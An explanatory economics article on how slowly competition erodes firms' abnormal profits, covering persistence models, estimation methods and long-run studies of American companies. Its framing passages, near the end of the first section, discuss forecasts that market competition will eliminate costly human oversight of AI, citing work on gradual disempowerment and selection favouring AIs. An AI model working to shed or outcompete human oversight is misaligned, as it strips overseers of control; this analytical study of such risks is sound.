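# How slowly competition erodes abnormal profits, and what this implies for costly human oversight of AI

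## What is profit persistence, and why should competition remove it?

Profit persistence is the tendency of firms with unusually high or low profits in one year to keep earning them in later years. Economists measure it from company accounts, usually by following the same firms for a decade or more and comparing each with the average firm. The subject belongs to industrial organization, the branch of economics that studies markets and firms. It bears on the old claim that competition eventually pulls all firms' profit rates towards one level.

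### Normal, abnormal and accounting profit

Suppose a firm has $100 million of assets, such as factories and stock. In one year it sells goods for $60 million and spends $48 million on wages, materials and the wear of its machines. Its accounting profit is $12 million, so its return on assets (a year's profit divided by total assets) is 12 per cent. Accounting profit doesn't subtract what the people who financed the firm could have earned by putting their $100 million into something else of similar risk. If they could have earned 8 per cent a year, then $8 million of the firm's profit only makes up for those forgone earnings. Economists call this part normal profit, and the other $4 million is abnormal profit. A second firm with the same assets and an accounting profit of $5 million would be $3 million short of normal profit, so its abnormal profit would be negative.

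Economics textbooks usually define profit as revenue minus all costs, including the cost of capital (Glick and Ochoa, 1988, *Classical and Neoclassical Elements in Industrial Organization*). By this definition, a firm with normal profit earns exactly zero.

Researchers cannot observe what a firm's investors might have earned elsewhere, so statistical studies substitute a benchmark, the norm, which is usually the mean or median profit rate of all firms in the same year. Abnormal profit is then the firm's profit rate minus the norm, which is plus 4 percentage points for the first firm above and minus 3 for its neighbour. Bou and Satorra (2003), in *The persistence of abnormal returns at industry and firm levels*, subtract each year's mean, which also removes the effect of booms and recessions that hit all firms alike. Gschwandtner (2004), in *Profit Persistence in the "Very" Long Run*, also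 divides the difference by the norm, so the 12 per cent firm is 50 per cent above it. Her norm is the median of a pool of more than 15,500 companies. She warns against using the average of the firms under study, because a sample of large, long-lived companies may earn more than the economy as a whole.

Because these studies use the average firm's profit as the benchmark, they can detect differences between firms but not whether the average firm earns more than its cost of capital. If every firm held an equally profitable monopoly, measured abnormal profit would be close to zero everywhere.

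### The competitive prediction

The economist George Stigler wrote in *Competition and the Rate of Return* (1963) that, under competition, the rate of return on investment tends towards equality in all industries. He said that economic theory contains "no more important proposition" than this.

The firm that earns 12 per cent attracts outsiders who would be content with anything above 8 per cent. Some build factories, existing rivals expand, and others copy the product or the way it is made. Supply grows, and buyers take the extra goods only at a lower price. Once the price has fallen by about 6.7 per cent, with the firm's sales volume and costs unchanged, its revenue is $56 million and its reported profit is $8 million, so newcomers no longer have a reason to enter.

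The same forces work in reverse at the firm that earns 5 per cent. Its owners stop replacing worn-out machines or sell up, and as capacity leaves the market, the price recovers for the firms that stay. According to Gschwandtner, competition eliminates firms with below-average profits unless they take corrective measures that restore at least normal profits. Profit rates therefore converge as high rates fall and low rates rise or drop out of the data.

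Direct evidence shows that capital does move between industries. Stigler assembled tax data on about a hundred American manufacturing industries for 1938 to 1957. The introduction to his *Capital and Rates of Return in Manufacturing Industries* (1963) reports that half of the industries earned between 4.8 and 8.8 per cent on their capital in 1955. Investment varied far more. From 1954 to 1955, the stock of capital fell by 13 per cent in one industry and rose by 28 per cent in another. Investment followed changes in sales closely, with a correlation of about .7 even from year to year, and the previous year's profit rate usually helped to predict it too. Stigler inferred that businesses anticipate much of the change in demand and shift capital before large profit gaps open, though he did not think this comparison of profits and investment proved it.

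The argument so far concerns industries, and equal profit rates across industries do not imply equal rates across firms. Glick and Ochoa trace this point to Marx. Competition within an industry establishes a single price, so firms that produce at lower cost earn higher profit rates. Capital that flows between industries evens out the industry averages but not the differences between firms within each industry. The standard textbook model, which goes back to Alfred Marshall, lacks these differences only because it gives every firm the same technology. New capital alone therefore does not make the profit rates of individual firms converge. The better firms' methods must also spread to their rivals, or the rivals must close.

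### Why theory gives no time scale

Economists say that profit rates become equal in the long run, but Stigler's definition of long-run equilibrium gives no number of years. He defines it as the state reached once enough entrepreneurs have had time to move to the industry they favour and produce what they want. Meanwhile, new disturbances keep arriving. Stigler imagines an industry that is expanding to meet new military orders while still investing in response to a discovery of resources five years ago and scrapping machines that became obsolete eight years ago. If large shocks came faster than firms could adjust, profit rates would never get close to equal, and almost any spread of rates would be consistent with the theory. The theory would then be nearly useless for predicting where investment goes. Stigler did not believe the situation was that bad, but he conceded, "This is an empirical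 question".

Marshall's theory suggests that industries with a lot of specialised, durable plant should return to the average profit rate more slowly, because such plant takes time to build and to wear out. Stigler tested this by finding the year in which each industry's profit rate was furthest from the average and measuring how far it moved back afterwards. Industries with more fixed capital moved back slightly faster, but the correlation was too weak to be statistically reliable. Economists therefore could not use the kind of capital in an industry to estimate, even roughly, how quickly its profits would return to the average.

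Stigler himself estimated the speed by measuring how long a ranking of industries by profitability lasts. From one year to the next, the correlation was usually between .7 and .9, and he wrote in the introduction that it vanished within about six years. His detailed figures show a less uniform decline. For unconcentrated industries, mostly those where the four largest firms made less than half of the output, the correlation was near zero after four years in 1938–47, but still .27 after eight years in 1947–57. For concentrated industries, where four firms produced at least 60 per cent of the output for a national market, it was about .5 after eight years in both periods. The eight-year figures average only two or three comparisons each, so they are weak evidence, but the correlation lasted longer in concentrated industries, as the theory predicts.

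Dennis Mueller examined whether competition removes firms' abnormal profits in a 1977 article, from which Gschwandtner and others date the modern literature. Mueller (2010) credits Stigler with recognizing the question's importance and remarks that economists had given it surprisingly little attention. Mueller grants that profit rates will never all be equal at one moment, since every period brings new gains and losses. His hypothesis is that if resources respond to profits and losses, each firm's profit rate should move toward a common competitive level, and every observed profit or loss should be a short-run deviation around that path. Mueller's *Profits in the Long Run* instead found persistent differences among large American manufacturers, and Baaij, De Jong and Van Dalen (2008) note that most studies from 1974 to 2003 found persistence of some kind.

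### Slow fading and permanent gaps

"Profits persist" can mean that temporary deviations from the norm fade slowly, or that part of a deviation never fades. Writers often conflate these claims, although either can be true without the other.

Two hypothetical firms both start with profit rates 4 percentage points above the norm. Firm A has no lasting advantage, but it loses only a tenth of its abnormal profit each year. Firm B has a lasting advantage worth 2 points, and the rest of its abnormal profit halves each year.

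| Years from the start | Firm A: abnormal profit (points) | Firm B: abnormal profit (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

For the first six years, Firm A is further above the norm, so a researcher with five years of data might well conclude that Firm A has the more durable position. From the seventh year on, Firm B is ahead.

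Researchers use a separate number for each claim. The persistence coefficient, λ, is the share of this year's gap between a firm's profit and its own long-run level that they expect to remain next year. It is 0.9 for Firm A and 0.5 for Firm B. Long-run projected profit, p̂, is the abnormal profit at which the firm's own series appears to settle. It is zero for Firm A and 2 points for Firm B. Gschwandtner notes that if competition worked completely, p̂ would be the same for every firm, apart from differences in risk.

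Bou and Satorra turn the distinction into rival hypotheses. They split each firm's abnormal profit into a permanent part, a temporary part that shrinks by a constant fraction every year, and a shock that lasts one year. In the extreme competitive case, only the one-year shocks exist, because rivals eliminate any advantage before the next year's accounts. The other hypotheses add a permanent part, a temporary part, or both. In their Spanish data, both firms and industries showed permanent differences. In such work, "permanent" means only that the gap did not shrink during the years the data cover.

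Slow fading of abnormal profits is consistent with the competitive prediction, which sets no deadline. A permanent gap needs explaining, though some explanations are compatible with competition. Stigler lists four reasons why profit rates would differ even among competitive industries. Two of them, imperfect knowledge of other opportunities and slow adjustment to surprises, produce gaps that should eventually close. The other two can keep a gap open indefinitely. First, investors may accept a low return in exchange for other benefits, such as the pleasures of rural life in farming, or demand a high return for bearing risk, although Stigler found no reliable sign of a risk premium in his data. Second, accountants and economists measure profit differently. Accountants charge research and advertising as costs of the current year, although both may bring in money for years afterwards, so a firm's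 recorded profit rate can differ from its true rate for as long as it keeps spending on them.

### Selection, imitation and the replicator equation

Profit differences also affect which business practices survive. If half the firms in an industry inspect every item by hand, the other half do not, and inspection costs more than it brings in, the inspecting firms earn less. They then invest less and lose market share, and some of them close. This process is called selection, and it changes average practice in the industry even if no firm changes its own. Inspection can also disappear through imitation, without any firm closing, if managers at the inspecting firms notice that their rivals earn more and stop inspecting.

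Economists often model both with the replicator equation, which they took over from evolutionary biology. In words, the share of the market held by firms with a given practice grows in proportion to how far their profitability exceeds the average, and shrinks in proportion to how far it falls short:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,x\,(\pi - \bar{\pi})$$

Here *x* is the practice's market share, π is the profit rate of the firms that use it, π̄ is the average profit rate weighted by market share, and *k* sets how fast the share changes. *Competition, Fisher's Principle and Increasing Returns in the Selection Process* (Metcalfe, 1994) applied this kind of dynamics to a population of competing firms.

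*Replicator dynamics in value chains* (Cantner, Savin and Vannuccini, 2019) derives a version of the equation from how firms invest. Each firm puts a fixed fraction *k* of its profit per unit into new capacity, or cuts capacity if it makes a loss. A firm's market share rises when its capacity grows faster than the market's. Because all firms sell at the same price, those with below-average unit costs gain share and the others lose it. If firms reinvest all their profit (*k* = 1), and the inspecting half of the industry earns 8 per cent on its capital while the other half earns 10, the average return is 9 per cent and the inspecting firms' market share falls from 50 per cent to about 49.5 in the first year.

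*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) shows that when only two practices compete, the change is proportional to the product of their market shares. For a given profit gap, change is therefore fastest when the market is evenly split and very slow when one practice is rare.

The same equation describes imitation. *Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sandholm, 2007) considers agents who occasionally compare themselves with a randomly chosen rival. An agent copies the rival only if the rival earns more, and is more likely to do so when the gap is bigger. Averaged over a large population, this behaviour yields the replicator equation exactly, even though nobody goes out of business. Market shares that fit the equation therefore cannot show whether firms went out of business or copied their rivals. Under imitation, *k* measures how often managers compare themselves with rivals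 and how readily they copy, which need not be related to how fast firms can build or scrap capacity. Imitation may be much faster than selection, or much slower where managers cannot see what their rivals do. The equation also cannot represent invention, because it implies that a practice nobody uses will stay unused for ever.

Some writers expect competition to eliminate costly human oversight of AI, meaning human review, approval or control that raises a firm's costs or slows its work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) predicts that companies that keep strict oversight would probably suffer a significant competitive disadvantage. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, sketches a scenario in which both mechanisms operate, as rivals outcompete companies that resist delegating to AI and companies with less capable systems copy better ones. How long a firm that pays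 for oversight could last depends on how strongly markets select against less profitable firms, and profit persistence is one indirect measure of this.

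## How is the speed of convergence estimated?

Most researchers estimate λ and p̂ together, from an equation that relates a firm's abnormal profit in one year to its abnormal profit the year before:

$$\pi_t = \alpha + \lambda\,\pi_{t-1} + \mu_t$$

Here π_t is abnormal profit in year *t*, α and λ are constants that describe the firm, and μ_t is a shock, the part of this year's profit that last year's did not predict. This is a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1), because it predicts profit only from profit one period earlier. A researcher with 20 years of accounts has 19 pairs of consecutive years. If she plots each year's abnormal profit against the previous year's and fits a straight line, the slope estimates λ and the intercept estimates α.

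### The partial-adjustment model

Setting both this year's and last year's profit equal to the long-run level p̂, and leaving out the shock, gives

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\lambda}$$

With this, the original equation becomes

$$\pi_t - \pi_{t-1} = (1-\lambda)(\hat{p} - \pi_{t-1}) + \mu_t$$

Each year the firm's profit moves a fraction 1 − λ of the way to the firm's own long-run level, so economists call this a partial-adjustment model.

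For example, a firm with λ = 0.5 and p̂ = 3 percentage points has α = 1.5. If it starts 10 points above the norm, 7 of those points are temporary. Half of the temporary part should remain after each year, so the firm's expected abnormal profit is 6.5 points after one year, 4.75 after two and about 3.9 after three. Expected profit approaches 3 without falling below it, but shocks can push actual profit lower. If a strike in the second year lowers profit by 4 points, the firm earns 0.75 instead of 4.75. Its expected profit for the third year is then about 1.9, and it climbs back towards 3 after that.

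Mueller derived the same equation by splitting a firm's profit into three parts, as *Product regulations and persistence of profits* (Eklund and Lappi, 2018) explains: a competitive return common to all firms, a permanent rent specific to the firm, and a transitory rent of which a share λ survives each year. (In economics, rent is income beyond what a resource needs to earn to stay in its present use.) If the norm equals the competitive return, p̂ is the permanent rent. Since α = (1 − λ)p̂, α alone is a poor measure of a firm's lasting advantage. Two firms with α = 1.5 have long-run levels of 1.9 points if λ is 0.2 and 7.5 points if λ is 0.8.

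### Geroski's derivation from the threat of entry

This algebra describes a pattern without explaining it. For an explanation, Gschwandtner and many others turn to Paul Geroski, who in 1990 derived the equation from two relationships: profits depend on the threat of entry, and the threat depends on past profits. In the version that Puziak (2017), in *The Persistence of Abnormal Returns*, uses, entry affects the yearly change in profit. With the lags stripped out, the two relationships are

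$$\pi_t - \pi_{t-1} = -b\,E_t + u_t$$

$$E_t = d\,(\pi_{t-1} - p) + v_t$$

E_t is the threat of entry, *b* is the amount of profit that one unit of threat takes away, *d* is how strongly potential entrants respond to high profits, and *p* is the level of profit at which they lose interest. The terms u_t and v_t are shocks. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

$$\pi_t = bd\,p + (1-bd)\,\pi_{t-1} + (u_t - b\,v_t)$$

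This is the AR(1) equation again, with λ = 1 − *bd* and a long-run level of *p*. If each point of profit above *p* adds half a unit of threat, and each unit of threat removes one point of profit, λ is 0.5. If a barrier keeps newcomers out even when profits are 3 points above the norm, *p* is 3.

The threat of competition no longer appears in the equation, which helps because nobody can observe that threat. Geroski and Jacquemin (1988), in *The Persistence of Profits*, point out that the threat of entry or imitation can affect profits even if neither happens. A firm may cut its prices because it fears a rival that never arrives, so counting new competitors would understate the pressure on it.

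However, the data reveal only the product *bd*. A high λ could mean that outsiders barely respond to high profits, or that they respond strongly but do little to reduce those profits. A series of profits also cannot show whether entry caused the adjustment. Cable and Gschwandtner (2004), in *On Modelling the Persistence of Profits in the Long Run*, call the entry interpretation widely accepted but cite two published critiques of it. A loss-making firm that replaces its managers and recovers would also have a low λ. Fast adjustment is therefore weak evidence that competition quickly eliminates less profitable firms, since many of them may have corrected their mistakes instead.

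### Half-lives

After *n* years, a share λⁿ of a temporary deviation remains. The half-life, the *n* at which this share equals one half, is ln 0.5 / ln λ.

| λ | Speed of adjustment (1 − λ) | Half-life in years | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 12.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.45 | 23.8% | 9.2% |
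| 0.80 | 0.20 | 3.11 | 51.2% | 32.8% |

Because firms' accounts are annual, a half-life of 0.43 years only means that well over half of the deviation has disappeared by the next set of accounts.

Papers in this field often call λ the speed of adjustment, although a higher λ means slower adjustment. *Profit Persistence in the Food Industry* (Gschwandtner and Hirsch, 2011) correctly describes λ as the "stickiness" of profits, but in the same sentence calls it a measure of the speed of adjustment. This confusion can distort conclusions. Gschwandtner found an average λ of 0.34 for American companies that survived from 1950 to 1999 and 0.19 for companies that dropped out, and she concluded that the second group adjusted almost twice as fast. The speed is 1 − λ, which gives 0.66 and 0.81, so the second group adjusted about 23 per cent faster.

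Averages of λ can also mislead because some firms have a negative λ, so their profits tend to jump from one side of their long-run level to the other. Gschwandtner notes that a large positive λ and a large negative one would average close to zero, as if neither firm's profits had any persistence. When she ignored the signs, her two averages moved much closer together, to 0.37 and 0.31.

Most published averages of λ imply short half-lives. *Persistence of Profits and the Systematic Search for Knowledge* (Wiberg, 2009) lists the average λ for 25 samples of firms from earlier studies. These averages range from 0.01 to 0.59. Twenty are below 0.5, which corresponds to a half-life of less than a year, and the highest implies a half-life of 1.3 years. At the median average, 0.425, a windfall of 10 points shrinks to about 0.14 points in five years. If these estimates are right, a firm that is still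 far above the norm after a decade has either a high p̂ or a run of more recent good luck.

This conclusion depends on the AR(1) equation describing profits well. Among the 5,303 Polish manufacturers that Puziak studied, the correlation between firms' returns on assets in 2006 and 2007 was 0.59. If every deviation faded at that rate and firms had no lasting differences, the correlation between 2006 and 2014 would be about 0.015, but it was 0.17. Lasting differences would explain the gap, but so would a mixture of shocks that vanish within a year and deviations that shrink by only about a sixth a year. Because an AR(1) model includes only one rate of fading, it would estimate a moderate λ for this mixture and could fail to show that some deviations fade slowly.

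### Why a unit root leaves p̂ undefined

If λ equals 1, the denominator of α/(1 − λ) is zero, so the firm has no long-run profit level p̂ to estimate. Economists say that such a series has a unit root. Each year's profit is the previous year's profit plus α plus a shock. A lucky contract that adds 2 points this year adds 2 points to the expected profit of every later year, so the half-life is infinite.

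*Firm Profitability* (Canarella, Miller and Nourayi, 2012) distinguishes persistence, in which profits return slowly to their equilibrium, from hysteresis, in which they may never return. Even when λ is below 1, if it is close to 1, a small error in λ causes a large error in p̂, the estimated long-run profit level. With α = 0.3, p̂ is 3 points if λ is 0.90, 6 points if it is 0.95 and 15 points if it is 0.98. Gschwandtner and Hirsch dealt with this by dropping every firm whose estimated λ was above 1 and then the most extreme 5 per cent of p̂ values in each country.

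Many researchers first test each firm's profits for a unit root and keep only the series where the test rules one out. Gschwandtner kept 85 of her surviving companies, about 60 per cent of those she tested. The tests often fail to rule out a unit root in a short series even when profits return to a fixed level, so she probably discarded some companies to which the model applied. She may also have discarded those whose profits converged most slowly. But her results for a larger sample of 187 survivors did not differ substantially.

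Gschwandtner and Hirsch also make an economic argument against unit roots. A firm whose profits keep drifting down must eventually change course or close, and competition should stop an endless upward drift. This makes a true unit root implausible over a very long period, but a firm's profits could still drift for the 10 or 20 years that a typical study covers.

### More lags and separate trends

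An AR(1) model allows profits only one kind of path back to their long-run level. Gschwandtner let profit depend on profits in up to four earlier years, and chose the number of lags for each company using an information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra coefficients. The long-run level is then α divided by one minus the sum of the λs. One lag was best for 78 per cent of the survivors and 62 per cent of the companies that dropped out, so the AR(1) model was usually adequate.

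When the model needs more than one lag, the sum of the λs no longer determines the half-life. Suppose a firm has been 7 points above its long-run level for two years. With a single λ of 0.5, the expected gap falls to 3.5, 1.75 and 0.9 points over the next three years. With coefficients of 0.1 on last year and 0.4 on the year before, which also add up to 0.5, it falls to 3.5, 3.15 and 1.7 points. Studies that report only the sum would treat the two cases as equally persistent.

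Cable and Gschwandtner tried a more flexible method, structural time series analysis, on 156 American companies. It splits each company's profits into a slowly moving trend, cycles of different lengths, short-lived persistence and irregular noise. They allowed up to three cycles, with starting values of 5, 12 and 20 years, and asked whether the trend in the final year was above or below the norm. The method works whether or not the series has a unit root. It uses the trend's position at the end of the data, while p̂ is a projection of where profits are heading.

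The two methods put 94 of the 156 companies in the same category (above the norm, below it, or not clearly different from it). The structural method classified 69 per cent of companies as away from the norm, against 47 per cent for the other method. It also predicted the last two years better for 100 companies, though Cable and Gschwandtner thought that neither method predicted well. The structural method needs long series and many decisions by the researcher, including individual decisions on 40 cases here. More importantly, it has no direct counterpart to λ, so it can help show whether a company is still away from the norm but cannot replace the AR(1) estimate of speed.

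### Many firms, few years

Modern databases cover thousands of firms, but often for only about ten years, too short a period to estimate each firm's λ accurately. Researchers can instead assume that all firms in an industry share one λ while each keeps its own α. Puziak did this with nine years of Polish data. He also measured each firm against its industry's average, so his λ describes convergence within an industry and excludes any lasting advantage of the industry as a whole.

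*Determinants of Profitability* (Stierwald, 2010) explains why ordinary regression gives wrong estimates of λ. A firm's lasting advantage raises both last year's profit and this year's, so leaving it out of the regression makes the estimate of λ too high. Giving each firm its own intercept (fixed effects) removes this bias but introduces another, which is serious when the data cover few years.

The usual remedy is the generalised method of moments, or GMM. The researcher first subtracts last year's equation from this year's, and α disappears because it is the same in both:

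$$\pi_t - \pi_{t-1} = \lambda(\pi_{t-1} - \pi_{t-2}) + \mu_t - \mu_{t-1}$$

Last year's profit still includes last year's shock, μ_{t−1}, so the shock affects both sides of the equation. The researcher therefore uses only the part of last year's change that profits from two or more years ago can predict, since those profits came before the shock. This method, called difference GMM, works only if shocks in different years are unrelated. Puziak used a variant, system GMM, which also keeps the original equation and uses earlier changes in profit to predict profit levels. Stierwald instead subtracted an estimate of the bias from the fixed-effects result.

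*Profit persistence in the food industry* (Hirsch and Gschwandtner, 2013), the journal version of their European study, bases its estimates on GMM. This method tends to give a more accurate estimate of the common λ but less information about individual firms. Subtracting one year's equation from the next removes α, and Eklund and Lappi acknowledge that the method doesn't produce the usual long-run parameter. A study that reports only a GMM estimate of λ therefore leaves out the level to which each firm's profits converge.

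### Transition matrices

Researchers can also do without the equation and sort firms into classes, such as the top, middle and bottom third by profit rate, and count how many move between classes each year. Cable and Gschwandtner note that Mueller used this approach in 1977 alongside other models. The result is a transition matrix, of which this is an invented example:

| Class this year | Top next year | Middle next year | Bottom next year |
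|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Middle | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Bottom | 10% | 20% | 70% |

If a firm's chances depend only on its present class, 54 per cent of the firms now in the top class will be there in two years and about 34 per cent in ten years, barely more than the third expected by chance. Researchers can compare these predictions with what happened. If half of those firms are still in the top class after ten years, firms must differ in some lasting way that their class in a single year doesn't capture.

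A transition matrix can show that firms leave the bottom faster than the top, which an AR(1) model with a single λ cannot. But it ignores movement within a class, and the results depend on where the researcher draws the boundaries.

### When λ itself varies

Estimating a single λ for 50 years assumes that competition eroded profits equally fast throughout. *Explaining the persistence of profits* (Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner, 2008) instead lets both α and λ depend on characteristics that change over time, such as the firm's market share and the concentration of its industry. In the simplest case, λ = λ₀ + λ₁*z*, where *z* is the value of one characteristic in a given year and λ₁ is its effect on persistence.

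Earlier studies usually worked in two steps, first estimating one λ per firm and then comparing those estimates with the firms' average characteristics. Crespo Cuaresma and Gschwandtner simulated data in which the true value of λ₁ was 0.5 and applied both the direct and the two-step method 1,000 times. When *z* changed from year to year, the direct estimates ranged from 0.495 to 0.504 and the two-step estimates from −0.12 to 1.23. When *z* was constant for each firm, both methods worked well. The test favours the direct method because the simulated data followed exactly the equation it assumes. Their equation for real firms also has no separate α for each firm, so λ could look too high if a firm has a lasting advantage that the measured characteristics miss.

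A characteristic can appear to affect λ under one estimator but not another. Eklund and Lappi let λ vary with how heavily each of 30 countries regulates its product markets. They detected no effect with difference GMM, but with fixed effects, heavier regulation was associated with a higher λ.

All these models assume that the pull towards the long-run level grows in proportion to the distance from it, so a firm 10 points above that level loses twice as many points in a year as a firm 5 points above it. Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković (2019) dispute this in *Exploiting ergodicity in forecasts of corporate profitability*. They studied 465 American companies that were listed in 1980 and still existed in 2016. Very high and very low profit rates were more common than in a normal distribution, and a model in which the pull does not grow with distance forecast profits better than autoregressive models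 did. If the pull does not grow with distance, there is no single half-life, because larger gaps take longer to halve. For example, if the pull were a constant one point a year, a gap of 4 points would halve in two years and a gap of 10 points in five.

Their model forecast best when they gave all the companies the same average profit rate. A shared rate can produce better forecasts even if each company's true p̂ is somewhat different, because an estimate from 465 companies is much less noisy than one from a single company's accounts.

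## Do abnormal profits ever disappear?

The longest records come from large American companies. Mueller's 1977 study followed 472 of them for 24 years from 1949 and estimated where each company's profit rate would eventually settle. Mueller (1983), in *The Determinants of Persistent Profits*, recalls that the most profitable eighth had a projected long-run pre-tax return averaging 46 per cent above the mean. If all abnormal profits were temporary, that figure should have been close to zero.

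### Mueller's 602 companies

The 1983 work, a report to the US Federal Trade Commission, is an early version of the analysis in Mueller's book *Profits in the Long Run* (1986). It starts from the thousand largest American companies of 1950. By 1972, other firms had bought 384 of them, 19 had gone into liquidation, 14 were untraceable and 583 still existed. Mueller took the survivors with complete accounts and added other large companies, which gave him a sample of 602. He measured profit after tax but before interest, and expressed each company's return on assets as a percentage above or below the sample average for that year. To each company he fitted the curve

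$$\pi_t = \alpha + \frac{\beta}{t} + \mu_t$$

where *t* is 1 in 1950, 2 in 1951 and so on. The term β/t is the temporary part of abnormal profit. It halves by the second year and is down to a tenth by the tenth. What remains is α, which corresponds to p̂.

Mueller sorted the companies into six groups by their average profit in 1950–52. The top group's average curve starts 78 per cent above the mean in 1950, is 37 per cent above it in 1959 and levels off at 32 per cent above. The bottom group's curve starts 68 per cent below the mean and levels off at 23 per cent below. The four groups in between keep their starting order, levelling off at 9 per cent above the mean and 2, 5 and 12 per cent below it.

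These percentages are relative to the average return, so a company's lead in percentage points can shrink even while its percentage above the average stays the same. If the average company earns 8 per cent on its assets, a company 32 per cent above the average earns about 10.6 per cent, a lead of 2.6 points. If the average return later falls to 4 per cent and the company stays 32 per cent above it, the lead is only 1.3 points.

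Individual companies often moved against the pattern of their group. Profits tended to rise even higher at a third of the companies in the top group, and 17 of the 100 companies in the bottom group tended to fall further behind. Mueller gives the example of Amalgamated Sugar in *The persistence of market power* (1986). It earned 12 per cent less than the average in 1950–52 but was heading for 53 per cent more.

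The average return may itself include monopoly profits, so Mueller tried to estimate the competitive rate in two ways. He first assumed that no company can survive indefinitely below the competitive rate, so it can be no higher than the level at which the bottom group settles. The top group's lasting lead over that level is 55 per cent of the average return. His second method assumed that companies earning the competitive rate should be as likely to rise as to fall, which was true of the fourth group. The top group's lasting lead over the fourth group is 37 per cent of the average return. Mueller also considered whether high returns were a reward for risk, but in the 1977 study the profits of persistently profitable companies did not vary more than those of the others.

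However, fitting Mueller's curve can make slow convergence look like a permanent gap. A gap that shrinks by 5 per cent a year eventually vanishes, but fitting the curve to its first 23 years puts the permanent part, α, at 39 per cent of the fitted starting gap. The corresponding figure for Mueller's top group is 41 per cent, so the group averages alone cannot show that any of its lead was permanent. The form of the curve also guarantees that the temporary part fades quickly, whatever the data look like. This undermines Mueller's argument that a longer period would change his estimates of α very little because profits converged so quickly on their long-run levels.

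### Fifty years of survivors and exiters

Gschwandtner more than doubled the period and used autoregressive models, which estimate how fast abnormal profits fade instead of fixing the rate in advance. She started from the 500 largest American manufacturers of 1950 and studied 85 survivors with complete accounts up to 1999 and 72 exiters that disappeared earlier but left at least ten years of accounts. She divided each set into thirds by profit rate in the first three years. The last two columns below convert her percentages into returns on assets, assuming a hypothetical norm of 8 per cent.

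| Group | Initial profit relative to the norm | Long-run projected profit relative to the norm | Initial return if the norm is 8% | Projected return if the norm is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, top third | +47% | +35% | 11.8% | 10.8% |
| Survivors, middle third | +5% | +9% | 8.4% | 8.7% |
| Survivors, bottom third | −30% | −14% | 5.6% | 6.9% |
| Exiters, top third | +45% | +9% | 11.6% | 8.7% |
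| Exiters, middle third | −5% | −19% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| Exiters, bottom third | −37% | −41% | 5.0% | 4.7% |

The top third of survivors kept about three quarters of their initial lead, while the top third of exiters kept only a fifth of theirs. The least profitable exiters did not recover. But exit did not always mean failure. Nine of the 72 exiters had projected profits significantly above the norm. Gschwandtner points out that most companies leave through mergers, so buyers may have wanted some exiters because they were profitable.

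These gaps reflect differences in p̂ rather than slow fading. The mean λ is 0.34 for survivors and 0.19 for exiters (0.23 in Gschwandtner's tables), so both groups lose about two thirds or more of a temporary deviation within a year. Gschwandtner tested whether all the companies in each group could share a single p̂ and rejected this at the 1 per cent level for both groups.

Only 33 of the 85 survivors individually had a p̂ significantly different from the norm, 22 of them above it. The correlation between a survivor's initial profit and its p̂ was 0.42, so initial profit accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in p̂. Some differences in profit do last in her data, but a company's profits in its first three years are a poor predictor of its profits over the next 47.

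The top third may not have stood 35 per cent above the norm in 1999, even though that is their projection. When λ is low and the series is long, p̂ is close to the company's average over the whole period, which was 37 per cent for this group. A lead that shrank steadily from 50 per cent to 24 would have the same average. A strong decline would raise the estimate of λ, so the low estimates are evidence against one, but a mild decline could go unnoticed.

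### Where companies stood at the end

The structural time series method that Cable and Gschwandtner applied to 156 surviving companies shows where each company stood in the final year. After 50 years, it placed 69 per cent of them away from the norm, with 55 companies above and 53 below. The AR(1) test put 39 above and 34 below. Most of the disagreements concern 48 companies that the structural method placed away from the norm and the AR(1) test could not distinguish from it.

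A company whose profits were away from the norm in 1999 had not necessarily been away from it since 1950. Profits at Arvin Industries and the Ferro Corporation had both crossed the norm and then moved away from it, Arvin's upwards and Ferro's downwards. The structural method counts both companies as unconverged, although their earlier abnormal profits had disappeared. At American Home Products, abnormal profit rose gently for forty years and then collapsed in the 1990s. The structural method puts it below the norm, while the AR(1) test, which gives every year equal weight, puts it above.

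The 69 per cent thus measures how common abnormal profits were at the end of the century. The share of companies that had kept their original advantage or handicap must be smaller. Even if every old gap eventually closed, new gains and losses could keep many companies' profits above or below the norm.

### The case that long-lived firms are all alike

Mundt, Alfarano and Milaković (2020), in *Survival and the ergodicity of corporate profitability*, reach the opposite conclusion from Gschwandtner. They collected accounts for 5,266 listed American companies outside banking, 498 of which had data for every year from 1980 to 2012. These 498 held, on average, 72 per cent of the sample's assets. They could not reject the hypothesis that these 498 firms were equally profitable on average and had equally volatile profits.

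They describe the survivors' profits as ergodic, which means the pattern of one firm's results over many years matches the pattern across all firms in a single year. Suppose 498 people each roll a die once a year for 33 years. If the dice are identical, one person's 33 rolls will resemble everybody's rolls in any given year, apart from chance. A firm with a permanent advantage is like a person with a loaded die, whose rolls will look different from the group's.

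Across the 498 firms, the distribution of returns on assets hardly changed from year to year. The median was about 9.5 per cent, and firms were on average 5.8 points from it. Mundt and colleagues compared each firm's 33 returns with the distribution across firms in each year, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A firm's profits in one year resemble those of the year before, so a firm can stay above the median for a long time by luck. To allow for this, they simulated 1,000 histories for each firm, with the group's median and spread but with yearly changes as large as the firm's own. They counted the firm as different only if its gap was larger than in 95 per cent of the simulations.

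If all the firms were alike, about 5 per cent should fail such a test by chance. In the data, 34 firms, or 6.8 per cent, failed in more than 30 of the 33 comparisons. Only nine had gaps larger than any in the simulations. These included Texas Pacific Land and Great Northern Iron, two trusts largely sheltered from competition, and Comprehensive Care, which had a negative median return and filed for bankruptcy in 2020.

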